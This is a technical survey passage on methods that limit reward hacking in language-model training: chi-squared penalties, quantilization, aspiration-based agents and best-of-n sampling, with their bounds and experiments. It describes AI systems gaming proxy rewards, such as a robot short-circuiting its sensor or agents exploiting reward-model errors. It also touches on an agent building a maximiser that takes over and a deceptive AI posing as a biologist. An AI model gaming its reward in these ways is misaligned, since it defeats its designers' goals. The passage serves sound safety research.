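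The paper illustrates χPO's advantage over DPO with a choice between four responses. In the case with 1,000 comparisons, the reference policy gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, each appear once in 2,000 attempts. A fourth response, worth 0, makes up the rest. About one dataset in seven contains neither rare response and so provides no evidence about which of them is good. If the fitted reward then favors the wrong one, DPO with β = 0.05 gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time, while χPO gives it 0.5% of the time and the decent answer 99%.

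The same β gives DPO and χPO penalties of different strength. In this small example, DPO avoids the failure at β = 0.14, where it gives the decent answer 94% of the time. But Huang and colleagues use a more complex construction to show that DPO can fail at every β. They also compared the two methods on the Reddit summaries from the original DPO experiments. χPO's advantage was largest with a small β and repeated passes over the data, the settings in which DPO overfits most.

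### Why KL is still the usual choice

Language model developers who use a penalty still usually choose KL, probably partly because KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, while chi-squared divergence compounds. Suppose that each of 1,000 tokens has a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 from the reference, independently of the others. The KL divergence is then about 0.005 nats per token, or 5 nats for the whole response, while the chi-squared divergence for the whole response is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1, or about 21,000. A chi-squared penalty on whole responses could therefore stop a model from changing its style slightly throughout a long answer, even if the change is harmless.

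Chi-squared is also harder to estimate than KL. A KL estimate averages log-ratios, but a chi-squared estimate averages the ratios themselves, and a response with a log-ratio of 50 nats has a ratio of about 5 × 10²¹. A few such responses can dominate a batch, so both chi-squared methods rely on clipping. However, clipping weakens the penalty on these responses, which are the most dangerous ones according to the theory.

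The experimental evidence for chi-squared penalties in language models is also limited. The gains on the small Pythia model were modest, and chi-squared did worse than KL in an ablation for *SpatialThinker* (2025), which trains vision-language models to reason about space. This does not contradict the theory, because the bound concerns protection from a misleading reward and does not predict which penalty scores best when the reward is accurate. But a developer whose reward is reliable has little reason to switch, and many recipes for reasoning models with such rewards have dropped the penalty altogether. The argument for chi-squared is strongest for learned rewards and for agents that act over many steps, where the occupancy results suggest that the choice of what to compare matters more than the choice of divergence.

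## Quantilization: limiting harm by choosing at random among the best options

The KL penalty limits the average logarithm of the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, and the chi-squared penalty limits the average of the ratio itself. Quantilization limits the largest ratio. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2015 and published it at a workshop in 2016, before RLHF reached language models. Taylor was concerned about agents that maximise a goal that leaves something out. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

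### Choosing from the top of a base distribution

A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, a set of probabilities over actions that the designers trust to be safe on average. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. The designers also supply a proxy reward and a fraction q. The quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy reward, keeps the top-ranked ones until their base probabilities add up to q, and draws one at random in proportion to its base probability. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that the base distribution can produce.

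In the three-response example from earlier sections, A, B and C have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3. At q = 0.5, the top half consists of C and B, so the quantilizer picks C with probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and B with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If a response's probability straddles the cut-off, only the part above it counts. At q = 0.2, the top fifth contains all of C's 0.1 and a quarter of B's 0.4, so the quantilizer picks each with probability 0.5.

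### The bound on hidden cost

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution D. Actions above the cut-off get probability D(a)/q, the action at the cut-off gets at most that, and the rest get zero. So if Q is the quantilizer's distribution, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates this lemma and Taylor's theorems with proofs.

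Let c(a) be the *hidden cost* of an action, the amount by which its proxy reward exceeds its true reward, and assume that it is never negative. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a)
≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = E_D[c]/q.

If the expected hidden harm is 0.001 under the base distribution, it is at most 0.1 for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. This bound holds even if the designers do not know which actions are harmful. The same quantilizer can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million response to at most one in ten thousand, whereas raising it to 1% adds only a very small KL penalty.

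In the three-response example, C has a true reward of 0, so its hidden cost is 3 and the average hidden cost under the base distribution is 0.3.

| q | A | B | C | Expected proxy reward | Limit on hidden cost (0.3/q) | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
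| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |

The hidden cost reaches its limit in every row because all of it comes from the top-ranked response. Designers who knew that the average hidden cost was 0.3, but not that C caused it, could subtract the limit from the proxy reward at each q and would choose q = 0.5. That gives a true reward of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the chi-squared penalty at its derived strength. However, the two methods rely on different information, since the chi-squared penalty needs the correlation between proxy and true reward, while the quantilizer needs the average hidden cost and the assumption that the hidden cost is never negative.

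### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Suppose the designers know only that the hidden cost is never negative and averages at most k under the base distribution. Taylor proved that the strategy with the highest guaranteed true reward is then a quantilizer for some value of q. The proof compares an arbitrary strategy S with a quantilizer:

1. Find the action whose probability S raises by the largest factor relative to D, and call that factor 1/q. All of the hidden cost might fall on this action, which would then cost k/D(a) each time. The expected cost of S would be S(a) × k/D(a) = k/q.
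2. The quantilizer with this q has the same worst-case cost, k/q. It also has at least as much expected proxy reward as S, because it gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as the factor 1/q allows.

For example, the tilted distribution at β = 1 has a largest ratio of 5.6, for C. A quantilizer with the same largest ratio also gives C 56% of the time, but gives B instead of A. This raises the expected proxy reward from 1.98 to 2.12 without changing the worst-case cost.

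A strategy has no guarantee if it takes an action that the base distribution never takes, because the base average doesn't include the harm from that action. Carey points out that this affects methods that choose the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity to demonstrations. When actions vary continuously, each one has a base probability of zero, so the harm from any single choice could be unlimited.

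The theorem's worst case places all the harm on the one action that the strategy favours most, as an opponent who knew the strategy would. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, defend this kind of pessimism. They concede that randomising would achieve nothing if errors in the reward were scattered at random, but in known cases of reward hacking the errors occur in the very states the agent prefers. Designers who know more about the hidden cost, for example that it is spread thinly over many actions, may be able to do better than a quantilizer.

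### Where a trusted base distribution would come from

The bound is relative to the base distribution. If the base distribution causes a disaster once in a thousand actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 may cause one every time. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe even if nobody has checked any particular apple. The overview also raises the questions of where trusted distributions come from and how to estimate their expected error.

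The average hidden cost is hard to estimate because it may depend on very rare actions. An action that occurs once in a million times and has a hidden cost of 1,000 adds 0.001 to the average, but a sample of 10,000 actions would miss it 99% of the time.

A uniform base distribution over all possible actions is easy to write down, but there is no reason to trust it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers with a uniform base, among other decision rules. Human behaviour is a more natural base, but designers would have to use a model trained to imitate people, and Cohen and colleagues' objection to using imitators as reference policies would apply.

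MIRI's case for quantilizers also depends on which actions are rare in the base distribution. A satisficer, an agent that looks for any action above some threshold of expected reward, might meet its threshold by building a maximiser and letting it take over. A quantilizer will rarely do this if delegating to a maximiser is improbable under the base distribution. That was easier to assume in 2015 than it is now, because starting an optimisation run is an ordinary action in a base distribution drawn from the work of today's programmers.

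### Errors that only overstate value

The proof requires that the hidden cost is never negative, so the proxy may overstate an action's value but not understate it. Carey dropped this condition and wrote the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden reward, which can be positive or negative. Carey assumed that the demonstrations that make up the base distribution have an average hidden reward of at least −k, reasoning that a teacher may leave things out of the stated goal but should then show them in the demonstrations.

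If the hidden reward of an action can be as high as c, a quantilizer's expected hidden reward is guaranteed to be no lower than

−k/q − (1 − q)c/q.

The second term can be much larger than the first. With k = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the guaranteed limit on the loss is 0.1 when c = 0, but about 10 when c = 0.1. The base distribution's good average may depend on small unstated benefits that most of its actions have, such as a nurse's habit of washing hands. These benefits can mask rare serious harms, and a quantilizer may lose the benefits while keeping the harms.

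Carey's other two cases reverse the ranking of methods:

| What is known about hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Never above some limit | Quantilizer for some q |
| Never below −c, no upper limit | Maximising the proxy or imitating the demonstrations |
| No limit in either direction | Imitation only |

In the middle case, maximising the proxy guarantees the highest available proxy reward minus c, and imitation guarantees the demonstrations' average proxy reward minus k. No strategy can guarantee more than the larger of these. (Carey's theorem states that no strategy can beat either one, but the proof shows only that none can beat the larger.) A quantilizer with q below 1 guarantees less than the maximiser. Every action it might choose could have a hidden reward of −c, while large hidden rewards on the actions it never takes offset these in the demonstrations'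 average. It would then lose as much as the maximiser while earning less proxy reward. If the hidden reward has no lower limit, the same construction makes the quantilizer's possible loss unlimited.

Quantilizers plausibly suit narrow tasks, where ordinary competent work achieves most of the available value and the main danger is an unforeseen side effect. They are less likely to suit an agent with wide autonomy, because its actions have long chains of consequences that could be unexpectedly good or bad.

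### One choice for a whole plan

The factor 1/q applies to each random draw. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and quantilizes each one separately at q = 0.1. A sequence in which each step has a base probability of 0.1 occurs once in ten billion attempts under the base distribution. If each step is also the top-ranked choice, the quantilizer takes the sequence every time. Hidden harm that depends on the whole sequence can therefore grow by a factor of 10¹⁰. A quantilizer that ranks complete ten-step plans and draws once from the top tenth limits the factor to 10.

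Stepwise quantilization is safe if the steps are unrelated tasks whose harms add up, because the harm from each step, and therefore the total, grows at most tenfold. In most dangerous plans, the harm depends on how the steps combine. Buying a chemical, renting a laboratory and hiring a courier may each be harmless alone but dangerous together. MIRI reports that Taylor had already found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

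Quantilizing whole plans instead of individual steps reduces performance. If the proxy reward of each step is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, quantilizing ten steps separately at q = 0.1 raises the expected total by about 17.5σ. Drawing once from the top tenth of whole plans raises it by about 5.5σ.

When the hidden cost is a sum over the states that the agent visits, an intermediate option is to limit how much more often the agent visits any state than the base policy does. This limit uses occupancy measures, which Laidlaw's team later used for their chi-squared penalty. Linear programming finds the best policy within the limit in polynomial time if the designers know all the states and how actions lead from one to another.

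### Quantilizing with a corrupted reward

Everitt and colleagues applied quantilization to reinforcement learning in which some states give the wrong reward. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives the maximum reward. They first proved that no agent can do well if every pattern of corruption is possible, because the robot cannot rule out that the shower is good and every other reward is false. They then assumed that at most a fraction f of the states is corrupt.

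Their agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the team assume that good states are common: for every δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a reward of δ or more. Corrupt states then make up at most f/(1 − δ) of the list. The others give a true reward of at least δ, so the average true reward is at least

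δ(1 − f/(1 − δ)).

This lower bound is highest at δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent gets at least 0.94 of a possible 1. Under the same conditions, agents that maximise the observed reward and agents that try to infer the true reward from it can both end up with almost nothing.

The team tested the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles gave 0.1. These are the average true rewards over 100 runs:

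| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (standard reinforcement learning) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with softmax (more random) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The formula gives δ = 0.8, which did badly with one goal tile. The guarantee does not cover this grid because the theorem assumes that good states are common, and most of the grid's tiles have a low reward. The results also varied widely between runs because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays on it.

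The softmax results show that ordinary randomness did not help much. Everitt and colleagues explain that if one action leads to a good state and a hundred lead to the same corrupt state, a random action almost always ends in the corrupt one. Their agent avoids this by sampling states instead of actions, so the protection depends on the choice of base distribution as much as on the random draw. Where an agent cannot stay in one place, they group policies by the states that supply their reward and sample among the groups. They describe this version as unsuitable for practical use because the agent would have to evaluate every fixed policy.

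### Carey's three experiments

Carey tested quantilization on three tasks with recorded human play, changing the reward so that maximising it led to bad behaviour.

| Task | Recorded games | Proxy reward | True reward | Behaviour of the proxy-maximising agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right at each step | −1 for each step taken | Stayed on the right-hand hill without crossing the finish line |
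| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time before falling plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Score in the game | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Kept the ball bouncing between two bumpers |

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the human games by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate the players' moves in those games. This ranks whole games, as the theory requires. Carey reported results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five random seeds. The baselines were a network that imitated all the games and a reinforcement-learning agent that maximised the proxy reward.

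In all three tasks, the quantilizers got more true reward than the agent that maximised the proxy. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, while larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, although the paper's abstract reports that quantilization outperformed the baselines.

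Video Pinball was the only task with a theoretical guarantee, because its hidden reward is a penalty and so can never be positive. Yet quantilization did best in Hopper. This is consistent with the theorem, which sets a minimum for the worst case but does not promise an improvement on imitation. In Hopper, people's games with more forward lean also tended to be better, so imitating the top games taught the network to hop better.

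The amount of data may also have mattered. The top 1% contains about 38 games in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. Carey notes that a trained network only approximates the quantilizer's distribution, and the approximation is likely to be poor with so few games to train on.

### Quantilizers under other names

Carey reports that Mishra and colleagues independently rediscovered quantilization in 2017 as a way to plan with a learned model of the world. The proxy in this setting is the performance the model predicts, and an agent that searches too hard finds plans that exploit the model's errors. Their paper does not analyse in much detail why the method works.

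Some methods used in language-model training closely resemble quantilization. ARMOR keeps only the reference policy's correct solutions, which produces the same distribution as a quantilizer whose q is the share of solutions that are correct. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, no solution's probability rises to more than 20 times its original value. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, is an approximate quantilizer.

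Researchers have made less progress on training a quantilizer directly. In a comment on the research organisation Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of risk-averse AI systems calls quantilization a cool idea but considers training a quantilizer an open problem. Reinforcement learning needs a quantity to increase, but a quantilizer's target depends on where each plan ranks among all the plans the base distribution might produce.

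### Why the method stayed rare

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on building quantilizers from language models, argues that they use too much computation for the improvement they give. A quantilizer needs about 1/q samples from the base model for each output and provides log₂(1/q) bits of selection, so a thousand samples give about ten bits. If proxy rewards are normally distributed, the top 10% of outputs average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the top 1% average 2.67, and the top 0.1% average 3.37. Each further tenfold increase in computation raises the average by less than one standard deviation, and also raises the limit on hidden harm tenfold. The essay suggests that training a larger model for longer would probably be a better use of the computation.

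The essay's other main argument is that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful. A base model asked to write as a good and capable biologist will usually produce something such a person might write. But if the designers pick the best of a very large number of samples, that sample may come from a much less likely author, such as a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. The essay concludes that quantilizers do little to make generative models more useful for alignment.

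One commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximisers, so they should be compared with maximisers rather than with an unfiltered base model. They are useful when the base distribution is safe and the task needs only mild filtering. The same commenter considers the statistical trade-off less important than the risk that the base model is unsafe, and suggests training a second model on the filtered outputs to avoid the extra sampling. Carey's networks similarly learned from filtered human games.

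Another commenter suggests training a model on its own outputs so that its typical output gradually improves. This does not avoid the trade-off, because if each round keeps the top tenth of the previous round's outputs, an output can become 1,000 times as likely after three rounds, the same limit as for a single quantilizer with q = 0.001.

The guarantee holds even if the hidden cost of a single action has no upper limit, contrary to a third comment. The proof requires only that costs are never negative and that their average under the base distribution is finite. But the comment does identify a practical problem, because nobody can estimate that average reliably when rare actions have enormous costs.

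Critics have also argued that a quantilizer is no better than a maximiser whose output is limited to a few bits. If strategies are sampled at random from the base distribution and listed, one from the top 2⁻ⁿ fraction will probably appear within a small multiple of 2ⁿ entries, so a maximiser can specify it with about n bits. Conversely, if the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, the best strategy that n bits can describe has a base probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q near 2⁻ⁿ does about as well. A quantilizer with q of one in a million would then match a maximiser with about 20 bits of output. Researchers who think an AI system can't be made safe by restricting its outputs would have to reject quantilizers too.

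The second half of the argument depends on a base distribution that gives every short program, including harmful ones, a reasonable probability. A distribution of human actions may not do this. The argument also compares only how well the two agents pursue their goal, whereas Taylor's bound concerns hidden cost. A maximiser could choose the one strategy that carries all the hidden cost every time, while a quantilizer chooses it with probability at most 1/q times its base probability.

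In Google DeepMind's published safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) reject quantilizers on grounds of performance. They group them with satisficers as designs that optimise less strongly, on the theory that reward hacking takes more optimisation to find than the intended behaviour does. They do not expect the added safety to justify the lost performance, because these designs restrict all of an agent's planning and execution. Everitt, Krakovna and Legg, three of the five researchers who wrote the favourable 2017 analysis, also co-wrote this plan. The judgement is a forecast, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that most designs for limited optimisation remain untested in frontier systems. They call for experiments to measure the trade-off between safety and performance.

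More recent theory supports the general idea of limited optimisation. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But under tight enough constraints, an agent can improve on the present situation even with a crude proxy. Designers would still have to find the right amount of optimisation, just as they have to choose q.

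### Aspiration-based designs

Some researchers propose aspiration-based designs, which give the agent a target for its expected total reward, either a value or a range, instead of a quantity to maximise. At each step, the agent chooses randomly among actions, with probabilities that keep the expected total on target. Usually many plans meet the target, and the agent chooses among them by other criteria, such as few side effects or similarity to normal behaviour.

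Critics reply that a modest goal can still lead to extreme behaviour. An agent that wants a fixed number of paperclips might disable anyone who could interfere, to make sure it gets them. This problem is serious for an agent that maximises the probability of reaching its target, but less so for one that only needs its expected total to equal the target, because extra certainty brings it no benefit. However, the second kind of agent still has no built-in reason to avoid harmful plans.

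The true reward therefore depends on the additional criteria. In the three-response example, suppose the target is an expected proxy reward of 1. Always giving B meets the target and has a true reward of 1. Giving A two thirds of the time and C one third also meets it, but has a true reward of 0. If the extra criterion is to keep the largest increase in any response's probability as small as possible, Taylor's theorem implies that the best policy is a quantilizer. In this example, it has q = 0.7 and a true reward of 0.57.

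## Best-of-n sampling and the training methods built on its analysis

Best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n responses drawn from the reference policy, began as a heuristic. Stiennon and colleagues used it to choose summaries in 2020, and the developers of Llama 2 later fine-tuned their model on responses chosen this way. Researchers then worked out its exact output distribution, found that it nearly solves the KL-penalised problem, and derived losses that train a model to match best-of-n with a single sample.

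### The output distribution and its KL divergence

Write F(y) for the chance that a draw from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) for the chance that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y only if all n draws do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. If no two responses tie, the probability that best-of-n returns y is therefore

πₙ(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

In the three-response example with n = 2, best-of-n returns A only if both draws are A, which has probability 0.5² = 0.25. It returns B with probability 0.9² − 0.5² = 0.56 and C with the remaining probability of 0.19.

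Papers on best-of-n usually give its KL divergence from the reference policy as log n − (n−1)/n. To derive this, replace each response by its rank u = F(y). If every single response is very improbable, ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, and the best of n draws has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is then

∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n−1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n−1)/n,

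because log u averages −1/n under best-of-n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. A real response takes up an interval of ranks, and merging ranks that lead to the same response can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. The three-response example shows the gap:

| n | A | B | C | True KL (nats) | Formula | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
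|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.137 | 0.193 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 1.42 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.17 | 1.40 | 2.30 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.99997 | 2.30 | 3.62 | 3.00 | 0.00003 |

The true divergence cannot exceed log 10 ≈ 2.30, its value when the model always gives C, while the formula grows without limit. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ nats, so it works well for open-ended prompts and moderate n. It is less accurate when one answer dominates, as with a question about the capital of France. On such prompts, Beirami's team found that the formula was a loose bound by the time n reached 20 with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

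They propose an estimator that uses only n and the reference probability of the returned response. In the three-response example with n = 10, it averages 1.21, much closer to the true value. The correction also makes best-of-n look better, because published curves of reward against KL, including those of Gao's team, used the formula and so overstated how far best-of-n had moved from the reference model.

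### The same limit as a quantilizer

Best-of-n returns any given response with at most n times its reference probability, because at least one of the n draws must have produced it. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit, so its bound on hidden cost also applies to best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q. In the example with n = 2, the bound is 0.6 and the actual cost is 0.57.

A quantilizer with q = 0.5 has the same limit as best-of-2 and a higher proxy reward (1.40 against 1.13), but its KL divergence is five times as large, at 0.69 nats. It excludes the lower half of responses, while best-of-n makes responses less likely the lower they rank.

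Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with rewind-and-repeat, which keeps drawing responses until one reaches a reward threshold. Its output has a quantilizer's distribution, with q equal to the chance that a draw reaches the threshold. Rewind-and-repeat beats a response from the reference model more often than best-of-n does for the same average number of draws, but less often for the same KL divergence. Suppose every response is very improbable and the threshold requires ten draws on average. Rewind-and-repeat then wins 95% of the time with a KL divergence of 2.30 nats, while best-of-10 wins 91% of the time with 1.40 nats. Lowering the threshold to bring rewind-and-repeat's divergence down to 1.40 nats reduces its win rate to 88%.

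### Why best-of-n is close to the optimum

A best-of-n response beats a fresh response from the reference model with probability at most n/(n+1). If there are no ties, each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one is the best with probability 1/(n+1).

In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) showed that best-of-n is exactly a tilted distribution with β = 1/(n−1) and a reward of log F(y) plus a small correction for drawing the same response more than once. The highest win rate at a given KL divergence comes from a slightly different tilt, which uses the rank u as the reward, much as IPO uses a response's win rate. The two tilts nearly agree for large n, because best-of-n then takes most of its responses from near the top of the ranking, where log u is almost equal to u − 1. When responses are individually improbable, best-of-10 reaches a win rate of 10/11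 at a KL divergence of about 1.403 nats, and the optimal tilt reaches the same win rate at 1.398 nats. The difference is larger at n = 2, where best-of-n needs 0.193 nats and the optimal tilt needs 0.173.

Best-of-n differs more from the usual tilted distribution, because it ignores the size of the scores. At the same divergence as best-of-2, tilting the reference policy by the proxy reward gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.32, 0.41 and 0.27. That raises the proxy reward to 1.22 but leaves the true reward at 0.41, compared with 0.56 for best-of-2. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that using only ranks makes best-of-n more robust to reward hacking. This is plausible when the reward model scores a bad response far too high, as it does with C, but the protection fades as n grows if that response ranks first. At n = 10, best-of-n returns C 65% of the time.

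Even this difference can become small when there are many possible responses. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) compares best-of-n with the KL-optimal policy at the same divergence, using random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes. The KL divergence between the two stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

Under strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates the β that matches a given n as, to first order, the standard deviation of the rewards divided by √(2 log n). With the paper's correction term, increasing n from 10 to 1,000 lowers β only from 0.73 to 0.32 standard deviations, so optimising hard with best-of-n takes a lot of computation.

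### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Generating n responses for every request takes a lot of compute, so several teams trained the policy π to sample from the best-of-n distribution πₙ directly. The simplest way is supervised training on the responses that best-of-n selects, which minimises the forward divergence KL(πₙ ‖ π) and requires no formula for πₙ. Mathematical analysis of πₙ made other losses possible.

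BOND uses a weighted sum of both directions of KL:

L(π) = (1 − w) KL(πₙ ‖ π) + w KL(π ‖ πₙ).

The reverse term requires the probability of the policy's own responses under best-of-n. The exact distribution gives this probability and turns the term into ordinary reinforcement learning, with the log of a response's rank as the reward and a KL penalty of weight 1/(n−1). Sessa et al. estimate the rank by drawing other responses from the reference policy and counting how many score no higher.

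They tested the loss on news summaries with a T5 model, setting n = 8 and using 16 draws to estimate each rank. Weighting the forward and reverse terms equally reduced both divergences and raised the average log-rank about as much as using the reverse term alone. With only the forward term, the log-rank stayed lower. They also report that a version of BOND improved Gemma models more than other RLHF algorithms did on several benchmarks.

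A large n makes errors in estimating a response's rank more damaging, and sampling the best of n responses takes more compute. BOND avoids both problems by training in rounds with a small n. The best of n draws from a best-of-n distribution is the best of n² draws from the original, so the target after ten rounds with n = 2 is best-of-1,024. The limit on how many times likelier a response can become than it was under the original distribution also doubles in every round.

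Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, minimise only the reverse divergence. Apart from a constant and the correction for repeated draws, this amounts to minimising

L(π) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − (n−1) E[log F(y)].

In their experiments on controlled generation and summarisation, best-of-n worked best. Their trained model came closest to it, with 1/n of the compute at inference, and did better than models trained with the standard KL-penalised objective.

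BoNBoN, which Gui and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a contrastive term to supervised training on the winners. The term has the form of the IPO loss and compares the best of n draws with the worst:

(h(best, worst) − (n−1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)))²,

where h is the log-ratio gap from IPO. The target is the average gap between the best and worst draws under the exact best-of-n distribution. With n = 8 it is about 18 nats. In ordinary IPO an engineer has to choose this number by tuning β, but here it follows from n.

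None of these losses guarantees that the probability ratio stays at or below n. A network with a small average divergence from πₙ can still make a few responses far more likely than best-of-n would. The bound on hidden cost therefore applies to best-of-n sampling, but not automatically to a model trained to imitate it.

### When more samples hurt

*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which best-of-n got worse once n exceeded 16. A quarter of the preference labels in that experiment were wrong, which is roughly the rate at which human raters disagree.

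*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains the decline with the error bound from χPO, ε√(1 + χ²), where ε is again the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's responses. For best-of-n, the limit on the probability ratio keeps 1 + χ² at or below n, so its average error is at most ε√n, a bound that grows with every added sample.

Too few samples are also a problem, because the draws may not include a good response. To measure this risk, the team compare best-of-n with a good policy π* and define its coverage C as the average of π*(y)/π₀(y) over the good policy's responses. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the true reward of best-of-n falls short of the good policy's by at most

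RC/n + ε√n,

where R is the range of the reward. With the best choice of n, the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3). No method can guarantee a shortfall below ε√C/4, but a better method than best-of-n can achieve one proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, the difference is roughly between 0.01 and 0.001.

Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, samples from the exact optimum under a chi-squared penalty, which gives each response the probability

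π₀(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β).

The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw N responses and find the λ that makes their weights, max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β), average 1.
2. Go through the responses in turn and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. Return the first accepted response, or a fresh draw if there is none.

The method takes about R/β samples, whereas rejection sampling from the KL optimum can take exp(R/β). With the right β, the method matches the theoretical limit up to a constant. Its guarantee does not weaken as N grows, because β alone controls how far the policy moves.

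The experiments give modest support. These figures are relative changes in accuracy from the reference model, Phi-3-Mini:

| Task and reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% ± 1.1 | +0.9% ± 0.9 |
| GSM8K, ARMO (7 billion) | +13.1% ± 1.0 | +12.4% ± 0.9 |
| MMLU, Gemma (2 billion) | +7.6% ± 6.1 | +14.3% ± 5.2 |
| MATH, Gemma (2 billion) | +15.4% ± 4.3 | +18.4% ± 4.0 |

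The clear gain came with the weakest reward model. The comparison also favours pessimism, since the team ran pessimism at its best β but best-of-n at a fixed, very large n. They point out that their tasks mark answers only as right or wrong, and in their theory a well-chosen n is already nearly optimal for such tasks. The ideal policy is the reference policy restricted to correct answers, which raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. The largest ratio of the ideal policy's probability to the reference policy's therefore equals the average ratio, and best-of-n needs only enough draws to cover that factor.

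### Finding the right number of samples

Another response to overoptimization is to keep best-of-n and look for the n at which true reward peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) calls this *hedging* and compares best-of-n to an auction in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, requires a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores, where the true scores might come from a stronger but more expensive judge. If r(u) is the average true reward at rank u, it solves

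∫ r(u)(1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

which is the condition for one more sample to bring no gain. In the three-response example, the best whole number is n = 3.

The HedgeTune paper states a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or has exactly one turning point. This is too general. Suppose true reward is 1 for proxy ranks between 0.4 and 0.6 and between 0.99 and 0.9999, and 0 elsewhere. The expected true reward then falls from 0.21 with one sample to 0.10 with ten, rises to 0.92 with 300, and falls to almost zero with 100,000. The theorem does hold if true reward changes direction at most once as proxy rank rises. Without that condition, HedgeTune could stop at the wrong turning point.

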